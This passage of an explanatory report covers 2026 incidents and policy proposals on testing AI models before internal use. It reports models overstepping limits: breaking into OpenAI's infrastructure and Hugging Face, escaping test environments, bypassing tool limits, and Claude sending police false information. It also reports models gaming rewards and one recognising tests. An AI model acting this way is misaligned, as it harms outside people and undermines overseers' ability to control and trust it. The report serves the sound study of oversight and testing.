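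Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. Since restoring access, OpenAI had not seen the model bypass the safeguards in any serious way.

The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, published in September when OpenAI halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns. He argued that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. OpenAI reports that better results on its new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is more reassuring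 than the replay, but OpenAI gives no figures.

### OpenAI's training pause, August

OpenAI also disclosed in July that its models had broken into parts of its own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, this happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

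OpenAI was training newer models at the same time, including Astra. Astra had no part in the incident, but early tests suggested that it might reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's research systems had already failed to contain less capable models, so the company had reason to doubt that they could contain Astra.

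| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may be "Critical" and pauses work on it that does not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
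| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra to a limited set of organisations |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

The disruption went beyond the two-week pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the incident the company stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. OpenAI moved safety work to more secure systems first, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move.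 When the large run restarted ten days later, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI does not mention discarding any training. Most of the work it describes was on security and monitoring. Its monitoring had focused on internal deployment and on reinforcement learning for frontier models, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

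OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, although the figure varies widely between jobs. If a job consisted entirely of running monitored models and the company had no spare computing power, monitoring would extend it from 10 weeks to 12, adding as much time as the August pause. It would also lengthen every later job. Overlap accounts for only part of this added time, because a company that finished its tests before using a model would still have to monitor the tests.

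OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had not announced a release date, so the length of the delay is unknown. The first organisations got access 27 days after the 7 August warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow within days. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a smaller group of testers. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the release did not have to wait for it.

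The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time. Astra never did, but this result is less reassuring because Astra tends to suspect that it is being tested.

### Anthropic's tests on real websites, October

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed that the company had also paused some work. Anthropic had stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It had also stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning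 for several weeks, though most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

Anthropic found that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests built by an outside partner. The partner's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a single testing company, Irregular, was behind similar incidents involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

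The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in tests that asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

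The October episode involved more ordinary tasks. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required permission or payment, and bypassed limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these actions much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

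In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic noticed two months later, according to Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026). Even if the police had spent only a few minutes on the message, the test would have wasted the time of people who had no part in it.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but may make the tests less realistic. Evaluators now have to build copies of websites to study how a model behaves on the web, and a model may recognise a test more easily on a copy than on the real site.

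### The case that overlap cost only weeks

OpenAI concluded from the July episode that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so companies should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. On this view, the overlap worked as intended, because OpenAI found the failures while access was limited and repaired the model before giving it to more people. In August, it lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, then released Astra within a month of the first warning.

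Some failures are so rare that more testing of the usual kind would probably have missed them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins, or one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, an audit of 2,300 sessions, the size of the main one for Mythos Preview, would have about a 5% chance of including any.

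In the UK institute's tests, though, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. The models and tasks were different, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but a fault that is rare in one kind of test may be common in another. A well-chosen test could have found some of these failures without thousands of sessions.

The correction that required the least rework came from testing during training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding disclaimers to gain a reward meant for honesty. The company changed the training tasks and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had detected a tendency to cheat for rewards only late in training.

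This example supports testing a model during training, but not using one before it has been adequately tested. Nobody outside the company had to do anything when the company discarded the three days of work.

### The case that failures moved into real systems

The two-week pause measures only OpenAI's own lost time, not the work of Hugging Face's staff, whose systems the models had entered. The July pause also could not undo the public submission, which other people had already built on. Counting weeks of delay makes the burden of overlap look small, partly because some of it falls on others.

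Some failures also took months to come to light. Irregular told the developers in late July about tests that had gone wrong in May. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic found it in August, because its first search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other case as serious.

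In the seven months before Anthropic discovered the January break-in, it trained Mythos Preview, used it internally and gave it to partners. In Cooper's rework cycle, the fault would have counted as undiscovered rework all that time, while people treated the test as finished. Testing in parallel gives an early warning only if someone reads the results soon. Anthropic acknowledged that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had watched some of the riskiest tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

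There is also some evidence that speed weakened the checks. In their simulation, Ford and Sterman assumed that people detect fewer flaws when stages overlap more. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could check them. Some of the tasks rewarded cheating or were impossible to solve honestly. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

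Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the summer's incidents. To investigate, it trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they caused the real incidents, because Anthropic chose the 80 tasks for their flaws, while ordinary training mixes flawed tasks with many sound ones.

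### Would waiting for the tests have helped?

Finishing the tests before anyone used the models would not have prevented most of the harm, because much of it happened during testing. Someone has to test a model's hacking ability whatever the schedule. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. If so, the test was more dangerous than ordinary use would have been. Making the test safer required better isolation, which delaying internal use would not have provided.

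An earlier delay, before the evaluations began, might have helped. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that the test environment is sealed before each cybersecurity evaluation. Testers should also check that the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the exercise. In the outside partner's tests, checking the environment first could have revealed the open connection before the models broke into anything.

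The July episode is the closest to a case of internal use starting too early, but even here it is hard to say what a sequential schedule would have achieved. Suppose, using invented figures, that thorough tests of OpenAI's long-running model would have taken eight weeks and the repairs took three.

| | Tests first, and they find the failures | Tests first, but they miss the failures | Use starts at once |
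|---|---|---|---|
| Staff get access | After 11 weeks | After 8 weeks | Immediately |
| Access paused for repairs | No | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Where the failures appear | In tests | In real use | In real use |

The repairs take three weeks in every column, so the length of the pause does not measure the harm from starting early. An early start gives the company eight more weeks' use of the model, but it risks failures in real use that a test would have revealed. For failures that the tests would have missed, waiting eight weeks only delays their discovery.

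Nobody knows which of the first two columns would have applied to OpenAI. It developed its new tests from failures it had already seen, which suggests it might not have thought of those tests in advance. But the model made its public submission during an evaluation, so long test sessions could reveal at least some of the same persistence. Neither company developed the same model with both overlapping and sequential stages, so the three episodes cannot show how a sequential process would have turned out.

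The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how likely an early start is to go wrong. On 7 August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, counted at least three occasions in three weeks on which OpenAI's test agents had left their environments. But Constantin later traced incidents at four companies to the same mistake by one supplier, Irregular, so they are not four independent failures of containment. Companies also have little reason to publish accounts of internal use that went smoothly, and nobody can estimate the likelihood of failure without knowing how often that happens.

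## Proposals to make developers wait for test results

In late 2026, several people proposed requiring AI developers to keep a new model from their staff until safety tests have run for a set time, and Anthropic began to try it. Doing so removes the overlap between safety evaluation and internal use. The effect of waiting depends on whether it delays the model's release, its use by staff or the training of the next model.

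### What has to wait

If only the public release has to wait, staff can keep using the model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues that such a delay can backfire. While outsiders wait, the company may use the model to build a stronger one, widening the gap between the models it has and those the public can use. If the first model has harmful goals, it may pass them on to its successor before anyone outside has studied either. The note accepts that a delay probably reduces the short-term risk of misuse, such as someone using the model to make a weapon, but recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment.

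Waiting before internal use keeps staff from relying on a model while its first test results are still coming in. The company can still train the model while testing its checkpoints. Waiting before further training removes that overlap too, but it also stops the work that would produce a corrected model.

### A fixed wait for each checkpoint

The most detailed proposal is *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted in November 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI researchers often publish informal work. Under this proposal, a company would use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until X days after registering it with an auditor.

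To register a checkpoint, the developer sends the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the developer later changes the weights, the hash no longer matches. A legislature would set X at ten days at first and might raise it to 90, because more capable models have problems that are harder to reveal in a short test, such as those that arise over long tasks or when many copies work together.

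The developer may continue training during the wait. According to annawang, blocking training would give developers a reason to take fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also let improved training methods accumulate unused, so the next model could be a larger jump from the last one.

Because training continues during each wait, the waits can overlap. If a developer registers a checkpoint every week and X is 30 days, then after the first month staff get a new version every week, and the version they are using is always 30 to 37 days old. Staff stay about a month behind, and the delay doesn't grow with each version.

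The proposal slows repairs. If testers find a fault on day 20 and the company retrains the model to correct it, the new version has a new hash and starts its own 30 days. This gives the company a good reason to look for faults early, but also a reason to leave minor ones uncorrected. In an emergency, the proposal lets the auditor allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident.

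The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer could not avoid the rule by making many small improvements, because each checkpoint would be compared with the last model that completed its wait. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "substantially" more capable.

### From 14 days to nine months

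On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He opposes stopping AI development but wants to slow it down enough to make it safe. One principle is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the waiting period.

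Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Both versions are narrower than the LessWrong proposal because they apply only to work on future models. Staff could use the new model for other tasks during the wait without breaking either rule.

The AI Futures Project had already discussed a much longer wait in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that companies do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They called their ideas tentative and had spent less than a week on them.

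Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The length of the delay therefore depends partly on results, but Anthropic itself judges whether they are good enough.

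| Measure | What has to wait | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong proposal | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 |
| Anthropic's trial | Using a new model to improve future ones | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same | 60 to 90 days at first |
| AI Futures Project's lag | Using a model for AI research | Perhaps nine months |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of one model | At least six weeks |

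Fourteen days is short by the usual guidance on testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an evaluation standard called AEF-1, which both give a figure of at least 20 business days, while fourteen calendar days contain only ten. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active testing.

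A nine-month lag is far longer than any of these tests take. Its main purpose is to slow AI development, and the extra time for testing is a side benefit.

### How much each wait slows development

The AI Futures Project has estimated the slowdown using a model of AI progress in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. It reports the median of a wide range of outcomes. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model.

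Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of instead limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
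|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence for a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
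| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself (Larsen and Dean) |

The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because it affects only one training run, while the company's other research continues. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the lead American companies have over one another, which is rarely more than a few months. A delay can take away much of a company's lead even if it does little to postpone dangerous AI.

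The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to secure its systems, the next model will be harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later.

Waits before internal use have a larger effect because they apply to every model. Researchers keep working with the previous model during a wait. If the new one would make them 10% faster, a 14-day wait loses them the equivalent of 1.4 days' work. But the next model then arrives slightly later and has to wait as well, so the losses build up. They also grow as AI does more of the research.

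These figures are forecasts about technology that does not exist yet. Gould and Bostock's results are close to Lifland's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both sets of results come from the same model.

### Days of use before a fault is found

None of these estimates measures how well a wait protects the company from a faulty model. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of a serious fault, testers keep working after the wait ends, and staff stop using the model as soon as anyone finds the fault. The protection could then be measured by the average number of days staff spend using a faulty model, counting zero days if the model is sound.

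First suppose that tests find the fault at a rate of 0.1 a day, so the search takes ten days on average. If staff start at once, the answer is 0.2 × 10, or 2 days. With a wait of *w* days, the fault survives the wait with probability e^(−0.1*w*) and then takes another ten days to find, which gives

0.2 × e^(−0.1*w*) × 10.

A 14-day wait reduces the figure from 2 days to about 0.5.

Now suppose that no fault can show before day 28, much as the diesel engine's endurance test revealed little in its first half, and that the detection rate is 0.1 a day from then on. Finding a fault takes 38 days on average, so starting at once means 0.2 × 38, or 7.6, days of faulty use. Waiting 14 days cuts the 38 days to 24, which reduces faulty use to 0.2 × 24, or 4.8, days.

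Finally, suppose the fault appears only in real use, at the same rate of 0.1 a day. The search then starts on the day the wait ends, and the answer is 2 days however long the wait is.

| Wait | Tests find the fault steadily | Nothing can show before day 28 | Fault appears only in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 days | 7.6 days | 2.0 days |
| 14 days | 0.5 days | 4.8 days | 2.0 days |
| 60 days | Less than 0.01 days | 0.08 days | 2.0 days |
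| 90 days | Less than 0.01 days | Less than 0.01 days | 2.0 days |

Developers can use the same figures to estimate when to stop waiting. Waiting another day adds a day's delay, and prevents a day of faulty use only if the model has an undiscovered fault. With steady tests, the chance of such a fault is about 5% on day 14, so waiting longer is worthwhile only if a day of faulty use does more than 20 times as much damage as a day's delay.

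With a slow test, the chance stays at 20% until day 28. The company should wait beyond day 28 if a day of faulty use does more than five times as much damage as a day's delay, and should not wait at all if it does less. A 14-day wait is therefore never the best choice in this case.

Real models probably have faults of all three kinds. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that some dangerous abilities may not become apparent until people use a system in complicated real situations. Gioino's *We can't trust them completely* (2026) reports Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, as saying that the tests companies had published may not have represented how staff used the models. To correct this, a company would have to change its tests, because waiting longer for results would not help.

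### Rivals and registration

A company that waits alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would be a legal requirement, so it would apply equally to the American companies but not to Chinese ones, which he estimates are no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases.

One reply is that the United States has a larger advantage in computing power than in time. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China and argues that this power will increasingly translate into faster research as AI does more of the work. Parrack considers two objections that would weaken the reply, which are that export controls on chips might fail and that China might pool its computing power when the US can't. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because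 Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

Neither reply supports a very long wait by one country. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

Developers might also register fewer checkpoints. If each registration stopped training for ten days, a company that registered three checkpoints during a 90-day run would finish in 120 days. A company that registered only the final version would finish the run on time but learn of any fault only at the end. To avoid this problem, annawang would let training continue. Registering early would then help the developer, because the wait would begin sooner.

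A company could still register its checkpoints properly and then use them too early. A hash can prove which weights the company registered, but not who has used them since. In the full version of their plan to limit computing power, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest using audited records of everything the company's chips are doing to check that it waited. If the records showed that a research team had run a model on day 5 of a 14-day wait, the auditor would know the company had broken the rule.

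### Limited use as the better test

After its July pause, OpenAI preferred to start with limited, monitored use rather than rely on tests alone. If the worst faults appear only in real use, a long wait for test results delays their discovery and gives a false sense of security.

A fault that shows up once in 10,000 sessions takes about 10,000 sessions on average to appear, whether ten people or the whole company are using the model. But a slow start limits how many more sessions staff run before anyone reacts. Suppose reviewers need a week to notice the fault in the records. At 1,000 sessions a day, the first 10,000 sessions take ten days, and staff run another 7,000 in the week before reviewers notice. At 50 a day, the first 10,000 take 200 days, but staff run only 350 more in that week.

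*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that internal use might help a company judge a model's alignment, but favors starting with lower-stakes work than AI research. For example, a company could have the model answer routine questions for a month before letting it edit the code that trains its successor. This approach is compatible with Amodei's wait, which blocks only work on future models, but not with the LessWrong proposal, which also blocks routine use.

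The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) goes further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposing that no company use a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Companies would first finish the safeguards against misuse. Patel argues that a model too poorly controlled for the public is certainly too poorly controlled to build the next one. Brinton made a similar proposal a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public*.

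Public use would reveal many faults that no test can. In the last column of the table, 90 days of public use would almost certainly expose the fault before the model worked on its successor. But the public would then be using the faulty model for the 2 days, on average, that staff would otherwise have used it. Many more people would be affected, though none of them would be using the model to train a more powerful one.

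### Harm that nobody can redo

The mathematical models of overlap assume that rework can repair any mistake, which limits how much a team can lose by starting early. In these models, if a toolmaker starts 20 days before the drawings are final, changes to the drawings can spoil at most 20 days of work.

Harm from a faulty AI model has no such limit, and more work may not repair it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that thieves may steal a powerful model's weights while the company is only storing them. The company cannot fix the stolen copy by retraining its own model. Delaying internal use gives little protection against theft, because the weights already exist. METR therefore recommends better security throughout development and early tests for dangerous abilities.

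The harm may also prevent rework, which requires people who notice the problem and still control the project. If a model with harmful goals does most of the work on its successor, it could hide the flaw from the people who would have to correct it. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that by the time such a successor is ready for release, it will probably be too late to intervene. No company has reported anything like this, so its likelihood is a matter of judgement, but the loss could not be measured in days of rework.

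A company can instead decide in advance how much risk it will accept, as Qian did with the number of faults left in a phone. In the invented example, 14 days of steady testing that find no fault reduce the chance that the model is faulty from 20% to about 6%, and 32 days reduce it to 1%. With the slow test, the chance is still 20% after 14 days and takes 60 days to reach 1%. If the fault appears only in real use, the chance stays at 20% however long the company waits, so it has to limit what the model can reach once staff start using it.
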